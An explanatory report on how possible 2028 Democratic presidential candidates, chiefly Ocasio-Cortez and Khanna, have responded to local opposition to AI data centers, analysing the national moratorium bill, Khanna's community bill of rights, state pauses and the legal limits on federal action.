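# The 2028 Democratic hopefuls and the opposition to data centers

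## What data centers are, and which 2028 Democrats have taken them on

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the storage, network and cooling equipment they need. Companies have run data centers for decades, mostly unnoticed. In 2026 the centers became one of the most contested subjects in American politics, as technology companies competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI) built much larger ones and planned many more in rural counties that had never had any. Several Democrats who may run for president in 2028 opposed this expansion to varying degrees. Their proposals range from a national halt on construction to rules that make the companies pay for their own power.

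### Servers, chips and megawatts

A company may keep its records in a data center on its own premises or rent space in one that another firm runs. The disputes of 2026 mostly concern hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that serve cloud computing and AI. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for members of Congress, puts their minimum size at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, and notes that some cover a million square feet or more.

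Power is a better guide than floor space to how a data center affects its surroundings, and lawmakers usually write their thresholds in megawatts (MW). The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 MW. A hyperscale AI center can exceed 100 MW, which over a year is about as much electricity as 100,000 households use. The largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households.

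The jump comes from the chips that run AI models. These accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel and draw a great deal of power. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027 a single rack of these servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak demand as 65 households. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that in 2024 cooling and other overhead added about 15 percent to the consumption of the computers in AI facilities, compared with 45 percent in the average American data center.

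Developers use these chips for training, which means making a model from large amounts of data, and for inference, which means running the finished model when somebody asks it something. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35 percent of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20 percent in 2030, with most of the power going to inference.

Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expected it to rise a further 75 percent in 2026, which would bring it to at least $700 billion.

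### How many there are, and how much power they may need

In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis, Seets and Radde (2026) used the industry database Data Center Map to count more than 3,000 operating data centers in February 2026 and more than 1,500 in development. The database's combined total had reached 4,767 by September 4, according to Hannah Wiseman (2026) of Penn State. These totals are only a rough guide. Wiseman points out that estimates vary a lot because "data center" can mean a few servers in a closet or a hyperscale facility, and a simple count gives both the same weight.

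Seets and Radde found that 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. About 39 percent of the planned sites are in counties that have no data centers today, and nearly half are in the South. Georgia had 94 operating data centers and 141 planned. Virginia, which already had more than any other state, had another 287 planned. Georgia, Arizona, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, all closely contested in recent presidential elections, together had 319 planned sites, about a fifth of the national total.

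The standard projection of data centers' electricity use comes from Berkeley Lab. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity. Their central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8 percent, with a range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. On the central estimate, data centers would account for a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

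They build the figure from sales data and forecasts for servers and chips. They work out how many machines will be switched on in each year, multiply by the average power each machine draws, and add cooling and other overhead. To get the ends of the range, they set every uncertain assumption to its lowest value, then every one to its highest. The estimate depends most on how busy inference servers are and how much power they draw while idle. Raising both from 20 to 30 percent increases the 2030 estimate by a fifth.

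The Berkeley estimate may be too high. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to come online on time. Cancelled buildings do not directly affect the Berkeley estimate, since it starts from chips, but chip forecasts are also uncertain. Between editions of the data, the projected number of accelerators shipped in 2030 fell by as much as half, even as projected revenue rose, because the market moved to fewer and more powerful chips. The central estimate also assumes that every custom AI chip sold worldwide ends up in the United States. The model leaves out any large change in regulation or power supply, so it projects what would happen without political intervention. Still, even the bottom of the range is double the 2024 share.

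National percentages also hide how unevenly the load falls. In Virginia, according to Lawfare, data centers already take 26 percent of the state's electricity.

### Who decides whether one gets built

No single authority decides whether a data center gets built. Cities and counties mostly control land use, through zoning and building permits, and opponents have won most of their victories at that level. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, from the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that more than 100 local governments had bans or restrictions by August 2026, and that the blocked or delayed projects were worth an estimated $64 billion.

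The developer also needs electricity. Most prefer to buy it from the local utility, a regulated monopoly with a duty to serve the customers in its territory. Lawson and colleagues explain that the grid has spare capacity in most hours of the year but can run short on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights. The utility checks whether a new customer would endanger supply at those peaks. If so, the customer must wait for new lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. Some developers avoid the wait by using their own power plants. About a quarter of planned capacity is supposed to be powered this way, though very little of it was running by mid-2026.

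States hold several of the strongest powers over data centers. Their regulators approve what utilities charge, their agencies permit most power plants, and their legislatures grant or withdraw tax breaks on data center equipment. New York has gone furthest, with a one-year moratorium (a legal halt to new construction) on hyperscale data centers. States can also overrule their towns, which lawyers call preemption. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* cites West Virginia as an example.

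The federal government has less direct power over data centers than the national debate might suggest. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission lines and wholesale electricity sales. It does not oversee retail sales, local distribution or most siting decisions, according to JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*. Congress could try to claim more power, but analysts cited by Amelia Davidson (2026) in E&E News warn that no court has yet tested whether the federal government can claim unlimited authority to regulate data centers. Meanwhile, the Trump administration promotes construction. Its December 2025 executive order on AI exempted state data center laws from a planned federal override of state AI laws. But the order also tells agencies to look for funds they could withhold from states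 with "onerous AI laws", and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that this part contains no such exemption.

Under this division of powers, the governors among the 2028 hopefuls can already change tax breaks and utility rules in their own states. The members of Congress can propose far broader measures, but to enact them they need a majority, a president's signature and probably a favorable court ruling.

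### The argument in The Nation

On October 14, 2026, The Nation, a left-wing magazine, published *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* by Ilana Cohen (2026) through StudentNation, its program for student journalists. Cohen argued that progressive Democrats, especially the presidential hopefuls, have seen in the backlash against data centers a chance to mobilize voters across a broad political spectrum while addressing local worries about affordability, health and the environment. The bolder claim in the subheading is that opposition to data centers can foster "a bigger Democratic tent" by aligning red and blue, rural and urban communities.

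Cohen then compares two proposals in Congress. One is a moratorium bill from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York representative and the best-known figure on the party's left after Senator Bernie Sanders. The other is a resolution from Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, setting out a "bill of rights" for communities facing data centers. Cohen calls them "seemingly competing" visions and asks which would better serve communities and which would appeal more to voters.

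Those questions can have different answers, and the thesis contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people dislike data centers across parties and places. The Pew map makes this plausible, since construction is moving from cities into the countryside, and Cohen cites a Gallup poll in which majorities of both parties opposed construction. The second is that Democrats would gain from this dislike. That doesn't follow from the first, because if Republican voters dislike data centers too, Republican politicians can also oppose them, and by August 2026 some did. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, its nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause".

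### The hopefuls, and what they told Axios

"2028 hopefuls" is a loose label for Democrats widely discussed as possible candidates, whether or not they have entered the race. Lynch (2026), in *Too many contenders and not enough oxygen in the wide-open race*, counted more than a dozen competing for position on December 4, with no clear heir apparent. In July, party insiders ranked former Vice President Kamala Harris first and Ocasio-Cortez second in Axios' *2028 Democratic power rankings, right now* (2026). Others under discussion include Khanna, former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg, former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel, Governors Gavin Newsom of California, JB Pritzker of Illinois, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland, and Senators Cory Booker, Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy and Chris Van Hollen.

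None of these Democrats appears to have declared by early December 2026. 2028 Tracker's *2028 Presidential Candidates* listed no formally declared candidate from either major party on October 7. In *5 Potential 2028 Presidential Candidates Who Could Jump Into the Race*, Griffiths (2026) wrote on November 20 that the biggest names, including Harris, Newsom and Ocasio-Cortez, were unlikely to announce before 2027. Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey, who was still weighing a run, said of the field that "everybody has a 10% chance", according to Political Wire's *Who Wants to Run in 2028?* (2026).

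These politicians are prospective rivals with no joint campaign against data centers and no shared platform on them. Several were recently recruiting the industry. Axios (2026) reported in February that Pritzker, Shapiro and Moore had been offering lavish tax breaks a few months earlier but were starting to retreat.

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 potential candidates about AI for its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. The questions covered Sanders's call to halt the development of AI that humans cannot control, a moratorium on AI data centers, and the risk that regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI. None of them supported Sanders's halt. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna supported any pause on data centers, and Khanna supported one only in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. About half of the potential candidates, including Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg,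 did not respond.

Silence is weak evidence of opposition, especially when a question about data centers is asked together with one about stopping a whole technology. Some who stayed silent may have been waiting for the midterm elections in November, as the progressive pollster Adam Carlson suggested. He thought the caution was a strategic mistake and wondered what would happen if Vice President JD Vance, a likely Republican candidate, came out for a moratorium before most Democrats did. Even so, the survey doesn't fit the picture of a field that has seized on the backlash. Two members of the House had backed a pause, and several other Democrats had taken up milder measures. Kelly's spokesperson said there should be "no data centers in communities that don't want them", while Booker and Van Hollen pointed to a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs.

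Democrats have taken four broad positions. Ocasio-Cortez, with Sanders, wants a national moratorium on new AI data centers. Khanna mainly proposes giving communities rights against developers, including the right to refuse a project. Shapiro, Pritzker, Moore and most of the senators would let construction continue under conditions, such as making developers pay for power or lose a tax break. Others support continued building, citing tax revenue, construction jobs and competition with China. The Trump administration is now the loudest advocate of this last position, but many Democrats were making the same case a year earlier.

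## Ocasio-Cortez and the national moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would impose the national halt that Ocasio-Cortez wants. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House on June 24. The bill is short apart from a long list of quotations at the start, but it goes well beyond what most people would understand by a pause on data centers.

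The two versions, S. 4214 and H.R. 9442, match in substance. The House text (2026) contains the same halt, conditions for ending it and export ban, and *US SB4214* (2026), an entry in LegiScan's legislative database, lists the two versions as the same bill. The Senate version went to the Commerce Committee. The House version went to Energy and Commerce and also, presumably because of the export ban, to Foreign Affairs.

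### What the bill would stop

The bill treats everything that one owner or operator has on a single site, or on connected sites, as one facility, so a developer couldn't escape the bill by dividing a campus into small buildings. A facility of any size counts as an "artificial intelligence data center" if it develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also counts if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

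The 20 MW threshold is fairly low. It falls within the IEA's range for a traditional data center and is a fifth of the load of a typical hyperscale AI center. The rack and cooling requirements are meant to identify AI hardware, since ordinary servers usually draw less power and need only air cooling. But a 25 MW center full of liquid-cooled machines for weather forecasting would also count, even if it never ran an AI model.

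The bill's 20 MW threshold doesn't apply to a facility that runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill leaves undefined. A 5 MW building that runs a chatbot for millions of people would probably count, but a court would have to decide whether a university's research cluster does. Supporters sometimes describe the bill as a halt on big facilities. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a release from the office of Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat, refers to "large artificial intelligence data centers".

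From the day of enactment, construction or upgrading of these facilities could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means crews would have to stop work on half-finished buildings. "Upgrading" is vaguer, but it ordinarily includes swapping old chips for new ones, so the bill could also freeze much of the computing power of existing centers. It would not shut down any center that is already running.

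### What would have to happen before building resumed

Congress would first have to pass one or more laws that "ensure" a long list of results:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
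- Any data center built or upgraded afterwards does not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It receives no government subsidy, creates union jobs, and goes ahead only if the affected communities have the power to approve or reject it.

Even then, the halt would continue until one of those laws expressly ended it.

Only the last item on the list is about data centers. A developer that brought its own clean power, hired union crews, took no subsidy and won a local vote still could not build until Congress had created a federal approval system for AI products and a policy on job losses. The findings at the start of the bill have the same emphasis. Nine of the ten warnings concern what AI and automation may do to jobs, privacy or human survival. The other is about the enormous data center that Meta is building in Louisiana.

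The bill is mainly about AI and uses the halt on construction as leverage, so its goals differ from those of much of the local opposition. Even if residents got everything they asked for on noise and electricity bills, the halt could remain in force because Congress had not agreed on how to share the wealth from robots.

The bill has no end date. A later Congress could repeal its conditions and let construction restart without any new protections for workers. But until Congress agreed on a law ending the halt, building would stay stopped, whereas now it continues when Congress fails to agree on AI. A president or 41 senators could prolong the halt by blocking that law. Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law, so the halt could realistically last many years.

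There is a good argument for not setting an end date, although the sponsors don't spell it out. The companies could wait out a fixed moratorium, but under an open-ended one they would need a new law before they could build anything, so they would have a reason to bargain over its contents. They would also have a reason to lobby for a plain repeal, however, which would be cheaper for them than federal product approval.

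In August, Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia called for a statewide moratorium that, unlike the national bill, would lift for individual projects that met certain conditions. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), a project would qualify if it did not raise water or electricity bills, did not pollute, and involved no secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals. Developers would then have a reason to fix the problems that neighbors complain about.

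### The export ban and the quarterly reports

The bill would also require the Commerce Department, from the day of enactment, to ban exports of certain computing hardware to countries without laws comparable to those on the list above. The ban would cover hardware for AI data centers or for any other training or use of AI models at scale. According to the sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, the purpose is to "promote global AI safety coordination".

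The summary refers to advanced AI chips and computing hardware, but the bill's definition covers any semiconductor and any product containing an integrated circuit, if the buyer means to use it for AI at scale. Few countries, if any, seem to combine government approval of AI products, protection against job displacement and a local veto over data centers. The export ban would therefore apply to allies as well as to China, and probably to nearly every country at first. It would also outlast the construction halt, because the clause that ends the halt doesn't mention exports.

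The reporting requirements are the least disputed part of the proposal. Every quarter the Energy Department would publish figures for each AI data center, including its energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, temporary and permanent jobs, and agreements with utilities and governments. Much of this information is hard for local residents to get. One requirement seems badly drafted. Each report must include a certification that the center has used no federal, state or local subsidies, but many existing centers have already received tax breaks and could not truthfully provide one.

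The bill's enforcement powers are weak. The department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill sets no fines, and a threat to withhold federal permits has limited force because most permits are state or local. The government could presumably ask a court to stop a developer who ignored the law, but the developer could then argue that the law is unconstitutional.

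### The case for a halt

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Sanders's office, the sponsors make their central argument, that the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Sanders called the scale and speed of the change unprecedented and said Congress was far behind in understanding it. He objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy.

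Ocasio-Cortez cited harms that have already happened, including immigration agents working with AI companies to surveil Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills near data centers. She blamed all of them on the lack of federal AI legislation and said Congress had "a moral obligation" to stop the expansion of data centers until a framework existed. Most of these harms don't come from new data centers, so a halt would not end them. Existing centers could still be used to produce deepfakes, for example. The argument for a halt is stronger as a way to get legislation passed. If Congress acts only under pressure, stopping the industry's growth would create a great deal of pressure to act.

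The sponsors also use the AI industry's own statements to support their case. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. A national moratorium would apply to every company that builds data centers in the United States, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by stopping. The export ban is meant to address the condition that other countries stop too.

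### Objections from inside the party

Some of the harshest criticism has come from Democrats. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the plan "idiocy" (Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium a fault line in Dem primaries*). Tim Kaine, the state's other senator, said a moratorium would tell other nations that the United States was giving up its leadership in AI. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed with Trump's interior secretary, Doug Burgum, that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

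Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez reply that the export ban would stop a global race to build dangerous AI and eliminate jobs. Sanders has also proposed working with China on AI safety. The ban only partly answers the objection. It would slow countries that depend on American hardware, but it wouldn't oblige them to stop, and it would give them a strong incentive to make or buy chips elsewhere. An agreement with China would answer the objection far better, but the bill doesn't create or wait for one, so American construction would stop at once whatever China did.

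The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Existing centers could keep running, so services would not shut down. But the objection would get stronger the longer the moratorium lasted, because demand would keep growing while supply did not. The bill's definition is also broad enough to cover some facilities that have little to do with AI.

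Other critics share the concern about costs but oppose a moratorium. Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that AI companies should not push infrastructure costs onto ordinary customers, but called a nationwide moratorium "blunt and economically costly". He would rather make developers pay the extra costs they cause. In March, large technology companies pledged to Trump that they would cover their own power costs. Critics say nobody can enforce that pledge, and Sanders responded that voters needed more than voluntary assurances. His objection doesn't apply to a binding law that makes developers pay, which several of Ocasio-Cortez's possible rivals propose.

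### New York's one-year pause

A much narrower moratorium is already in force in Ocasio-Cortez's home state. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state to halt new hyperscale data centers. The legislature had already passed a bill with a one-year moratorium, but Hochul acted on her own, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium by April, but it had not taken effect when New York acted.

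Hochul's order stops new permits for large data centers for up to a year while officials write rules to protect residents and the environment. She gave local reasons for it, saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" or with water and noise problems (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Her order doesn't depend on what Congress decides about AI products or job losses.

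New York's one-year moratorium halted $10 billion of planned development, according to the trade publication Bisnow in *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). The state will lose that money only if developers give up or go elsewhere. New power lines or plants often take several years, so some projects may lose little time to the delay.

New York shows that a state can impose a pause without shutting down its existing data centers, and it will soon show whether officials can write good rules under a deadline. But it is poor evidence for what a national halt would do, because developers who can't build in New York can build in Pennsylvania or Ohio and install their chips there. A national halt would leave them no other state to build in, which is why its supporters think it would be effective and its critics think it would be so damaging.

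### The bill's support, and its chances after the midterms

Sanders started this campaign by calling for a national moratorium in late 2025. Months later, he introduced S. 4214 without a cosponsor. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, nine Democrats joined her. By the end of August she had 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026), and neither chamber had done more than send its version to committee.

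The fourteen are a small share of the more than 200 Democrats in the House, but they are a more varied group than the bill's reputation suggests. Sewell and Shomari Figures represent Alabama, Steve Cohen represents Memphis, and André Carson represents Indianapolis. Election pressure may have moved some of them. Portuondo found in April that Cohen and Carson had both backed a federal moratorium while facing primary challengers who demanded one. Cohen's opponent, Justin Pearson, called it "our bridge issue" between small towns and big cities. The Nation made a similar argument six months later.

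The most important convert was Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the House bill sits. He endorsed a national moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced hers. Within a week, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that his call had gained little support among colleagues. By late July he had softened it. In *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026), he said he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, with a moratorium as the threat if Congress failed to agree. He compared this with New York, where the pause came first and the rules are to follow, and said the two approaches were "kind of both saying the same thing". Under his plan, however, developers could keep building during the negotiations, whereas in New York they have to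 wait for the rules.

In November Democrats won a large majority in the House and took the Senate, so Pallone is in line to become chairman. Several supporters of the moratorium will also have more power. On November 17, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts spoke outside the Capitol and called for the bill to be passed. He is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls the terms on which bills reach the House floor. According to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected members, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also urged a moratorium. Sanders told Democrats after the election that they had "no more excuses" and must deliver one.

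The party's leaders were much less supportive before the election. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said the moratorium was not a position he had articulated. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said the party wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not said "Don't build data centers." Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on Pallone's committee, did not support a halt either. Republicans will be in the minority, but most still oppose one. Brett Guthrie, the outgoing chairman of Energy and Commerce, remained firmly against a pause in mid-November, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*. However, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had just called for a moratorium.

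The present bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats plan many bills on AI and data centers for the new Congress, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). A moratorium could get a hearing and perhaps a House vote. To become law, it would need 60 votes in the Senate under the usual rules, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. That is very unlikely before the next presidential election. Until then, the bill will matter mainly as a threat in negotiations over milder rules and as a test of where Democratic candidates stand.

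### How Ocasio-Cortez has used the issue

Her best-known moment on data centers came at a House hearing in the spring, when she held up jars of brown water. She said they came from Morgan County, Georgia, where Meta had built a data center, and she questioned Jessica Kramer, an Environmental Protection Agency official, about them. The exchange went viral, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. No one could tell from the jars alone what had dirtied the water, and Ocasio-Cortez called for Congress to investigate how data centers affect water quality. The example was well chosen politically because it had a representative from the Bronx and Queens speaking for well owners in the rural South, in a state that both parties contest.

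Axios also counted her among five progressives who openly challenge the political money linked to AI companies. Sanders has been the most explicit of them, calling on Democrats to refuse money from super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and especially from those tied to AI. The moratorium fits this message because it presents the dispute as one between ordinary people and a few very rich men.

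Ocasio-Cortez has not gone as far as Sanders on AI itself. When Axios asked in August, she did not endorse his wider call to halt uncontrollable AI. The publicity for the bill had also softened by then. The joint release in March called the bill a pause in the development of AI and warned of products that threaten "the future of humanity". The June release from her own office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), called it a temporary prohibition on building data centers and replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability".

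The change in wording may mean little, since her quoted statement still refers to "existential harm" and her bill still contains the phrase about humanity. But to voters who care about their bills and water, a halt on construction near homes is easier to defend than a halt on a technology many of them use. Her bill ties the two together, so if she runs for president on it, her opponents can ask why a town that wants a data center, and has won good terms for one, should have to wait until Congress has settled the future of AI.

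## Khanna and the right of communities to refuse

Ro Khanna's plan, which he calls the Data Center Bill of Rights, would let towns decide whether to accept a data center. He introduced it in the House on August 3, 2026, as H. Res. 1471, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2026), and announced it on August 6. It is a resolution, not a bill, so adopting it would not change any law.

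### The ten rights

The resolution's text starts from a general right of every affected American and community to oppose AI data centers, followed by ten specific rights. They fall into seven groups:

- Siting: communities could keep data centers out of residential areas and at least 2,500 feet away from any home, hospital, nursing home, school or childcare center.
- Refusal: communities could reject any project through a "transparent community process", and states could not overrule a county or municipality that prohibited or regulated data centers. A related right covers statewide pauses, which would last until the state had protected electricity bills and water supplies and given communities a real say.
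- Rates: communities could demand that households and small businesses pay no more for electricity.
- Environment: they could require clean and reliable energy and strict limits on noise and air pollution.
- Disclosure: before approval they would receive an independent public report on the project's effects on power demand, bills, health, rents and jobs. Operators would also have to tell the local water provider how much they expect to use, get its written finding that the project is compatible with the supply, and report their use twice a year.
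- Benefits: communities could require an enforceable community benefit agreement, a contract in which the developer promises money, services or jobs. The suggested benefits include affordable housing, job training and even local venture capital.
- Taxes: companies would pay their fair share of state and local taxes. Any subsidy would come with labor standards and a clawback, which lets the government recover the money if the company breaks the terms.

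The resolution is loosely drafted, with no size threshold and no definition of an AI data center. It also leaves "community" undefined, which would matter whenever a township wanted a project and its county did not. *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026), the release from his office, describes the siting rule as a prohibition, but the resolution only gives communities the right to impose one, so a town could presumably let a developer build closer. A right to "demand" stable rates is also weaker than a guarantee, since state regulators set the rates and could refuse.

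Khanna's bill opens with findings about secret deals, water, pollution, noise and the small number of permanent jobs. None mentions mass unemployment or human extinction, the subjects of most of the moratorium bill's warnings. Khanna addresses AI's effect on jobs separately. At a Philadelphia event in late July, he proposed taxing AI and robots more heavily than human workers and creating a federal jobs program (Cole, 2026, *Khanna proposes data center bill*).

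### What would make the rights binding

A "sense of the House" resolution records the opinion of one chamber. It never goes to the president for signature and has no force of law, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Federal agencies do watch such resolutions as an early sign of what Congress may do. But if the House adopted Khanna's, it would only be declaring that Congress should enact a Data Center Bill of Rights. Somebody would still have to write that law, and both chambers would have to pass it. Khanna's resolution will lapse in early January, along with the moratorium bill.

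Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, has since introduced a similarly named bill that would be binding, the Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act. According to *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026), it would create an office in the Energy Department to issue permits for building and running data centers. To get a permit, a developer would have to cover its project's electricity and environmental costs, pay for an environmental review, and reach agreements with local governments on roads and emergency services. Existing covered centers would need permits from 2028.

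Dingell's bill sets specific duties and provides for enforcement, which Khanna's resolution does not, but it seems to leave out his main idea, a community's right to refuse. The office would publish each application within 30 days and let residents comment, which is much weaker than letting them refuse. The required agreements might give a town some leverage, depending on what would happen if it declined to sign.

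### From the "Singapore model" to statewide pauses

Throughout the first half of 2026, Khanna opposed a moratorium. On February 20 he appeared with Sanders at Stanford University, where Sanders repeated his call for a national halt. Gambino's *'Slow this thing down'* reports that Khanna wanted to "steer" AI instead and favored a "Singapore model" that emphasized renewable energy and efficient water use. He told reporters afterwards that technology companies should pay when their data centers strained local power systems, as San José Spotlight (2026) reported. This was partly a local concern, because Santa Clara, a city in his district, runs its own electric utility.

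In April he again said he did not support a moratorium. He proposed a "new social contract" under which data centers would supply renewable energy, use dry cooling, pay for their electricity and invest in local infrastructure (Broadband Breakfast, *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for 'New Social Contract' for AI*, 2026). By late May he was calling data centers largely "extractive", but Axios still described his refusal to back a moratorium as his biggest break from Sanders.

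Khanna's position changed during a 15-county tour of Pennsylvania, where he grew up. At the first stop, in Philadelphia, he said moratoriums should be a "state-by-state, community-by-community decision". By the end he wanted a statewide pause. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that data centers had come up more than any other issue and that the anger had surprised him (*A new federal 'Data Center Bill of Rights'*, 2026). He had found pockets of opposition in other states, but in Pennsylvania it was widespread. Developers had proposed five data centers close together in King of Prussia, outside Philadelphia, and a 2-million-square-foot data center in nearby Conshohocken.

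Later in August he told Axios that he also supported pauses in Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said data centers had been "shoved down the throats of communities". Those two states and Pennsylvania are among the most closely contested in presidential elections. Virginia and Georgia, which have far more construction planned than Pennsylvania, were not on his list. He may have been responding to what he heard on his travels, but the choice also suits a presidential campaign. At the end of August, LegiScan did not list him among the sponsors of the national moratorium bill.

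Khanna takes some political risk on this issue because he represents much of Silicon Valley. He told the Inquirer that some of his own constituents were "not going to like" a pause. His argument is mostly about fairness. He said that gas companies at least offered royalty checks when they came to drill in Pennsylvania, while data center developers offered communities nothing comparable and collected tax breaks as well. His comparison is too sweeping, since some host communities receive substantial tax revenue. But royalties go directly to households, so residents can see what they are getting in return for the disruption.

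The tour earned Khanna some useful praise. An Inquirer editorial, *Pennsylvania's data center boom needs a pause* (2026), suggested that the California congressman was more in tune with Pennsylvanians than their own leaders were. Shapiro, the state's governor and a possible rival in 2028, had proposed guidelines for data centers but no pause.

### What 2,500 feet would leave

The 2,500-foot distance also comes from gas drilling. In Washington County, in the state's southwest, Khanna met people who are paid to host gas wells and heard about demands to keep wells that far from homes. A grand jury had recommended the distance in a 2020 report on fracking, which Shapiro released as attorney general. Pennsylvania did not adopt it and still requires only 500 feet. Khanna accepts that data centers and gas wells pose different hazards, and the figure is not directly based on how far a data center's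 noise or generator exhaust travels.

A single house would rule out all the land within 2,500 feet of it, a circle of about 450 acres, or 0.7 square miles. A site would need a larger area without homes, because every part of it must be at least 2,500 feet from the nearest house. For a round site of 100 acres, that area would be about 975 acres, including the site itself.

In a suburb, this amounts to a ban. A 450-acre circle has room for about 1,800 houses on quarter-acre lots, and each house has its own circle. A developer would have to find land almost half a mile from the nearest home, and places like King of Prussia and Conshohocken probably have none. The rule would also exclude many old industrial sites, which often have houses nearby. The Conshohocken project, for example, is near a closed steel mill.

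Farm country has more room, though less than one might expect. Surveyors divided much of the rural Midwest into one-mile squares of 640 acres each, with roads along many of the edges. A farmhouse in the middle of one side would rule out a half-circle of about 225 acres inside the square, leaving 415. One farmhouse in the middle of each side, which is close to the worst arrangement for a developer, would rule out all but about 4 acres. Four houses clustered at one corner would leave more than 500 acres.

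But a developer that can afford to buy out four farmhouses can't buy out a suburb, so if many communities used the rule, it would probably speed up the move into the countryside that the Pew analysis found. The rule would protect rural people who live near a proposed site and refuse to sell, but it would also make their area more attractive to developers than the suburbs.

### Can Congress protect a town from its own state?

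American cities and counties have only the powers that their states give them. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may change or withdraw those powers as it pleases. A state can therefore stop its towns from making their own decisions about data centers, unless the state's constitution protects local government. Khanna wants Congress to prevent this, but two later rulings make that difficult.

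*Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) concerned a federal law that stopped states from prohibiting "any entity" from offering telecommunications services. The Court let Missouri keep its ban on towns offering them, because Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to free towns from state control. Congress could fix that with clearer wording. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, is a more serious obstacle. The Court ruled that Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws or forbid them from doing so. A federal law that told states not to overrule their towns on data centers would look very much like such a prohibition.

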